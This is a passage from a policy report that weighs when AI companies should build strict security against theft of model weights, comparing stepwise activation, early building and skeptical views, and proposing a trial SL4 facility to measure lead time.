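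| Build early, whatever the order | The lead time; how far ahead anyone can forecast | A company builds strict security within months of deciding to |
| Strict security should not be the priority | Whether one company can build it at all; how much a thief gains; the open-weight lag | A company reaches SL4 without losing its place, or the lag grows well beyond a year |

The stepwise view depends on tests giving more warning than the time needed to put strict security in place. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical capability 25 days after suspecting it, which weakens the case for the stepwise view if a company has to build strict security from nothing. This would be much less of a problem for a company that could switch strict security on in six months, especially if its tests had shown steady progress beforehand. People on both sides may therefore accept stepwise activation after early preparation.

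People who treat automated research as the deadline do so mainly because they think a state would gain far more from stealing a research model than a hacking or weapons model. If they are right, cyber ability doesn't affect when strict security is due, and the deadline in the weapons-first order would be month 24 instead of month 15. Evidence that automated research speeds up progress very little, perhaps because computing power runs short, would move the deadline even later.

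The argument for building strict security early barely depends on the order in which dangerous capabilities arrive. Its supporters expect the security to take so long to build that, whichever capability comes first, work should already have started. Their argument would be weaker if someone could accurately forecast dangerous capabilities three years ahead, or if AI cut the time needed to build the security to less than a year.

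The fourth group doubts that calculating the start date is useful. If no single company can build strict security without stopping development, no company could meet any start date alone. AI Lab Watch agrees that acting alone would make a company less competitive, but concludes that companies should say publicly what security they would adopt if their rivals adopted it too.

Everyone would learn from a confirmed theft of model weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. If criminals stole weights from a company that outsiders had rated at SL3, the security level thought sufficient to stop criminals would be too low, and preparing to stop them would take longer than RAND's 6 to 12 months. If a state stole a leading model and its own AI programme then jumped ahead, that would directly support the worry about automated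 research. A theft followed by little visible change would be harder to interpret, because a state could be using the model secretly.

A company could test the lead time without waiting for a theft by building one SL4 or SL5 facility, moving a real model into it, and recording how long this took and how much work its researchers lost. This would show whether six-month activation is realistic and replace the least certain number in the calculation with a measurement.
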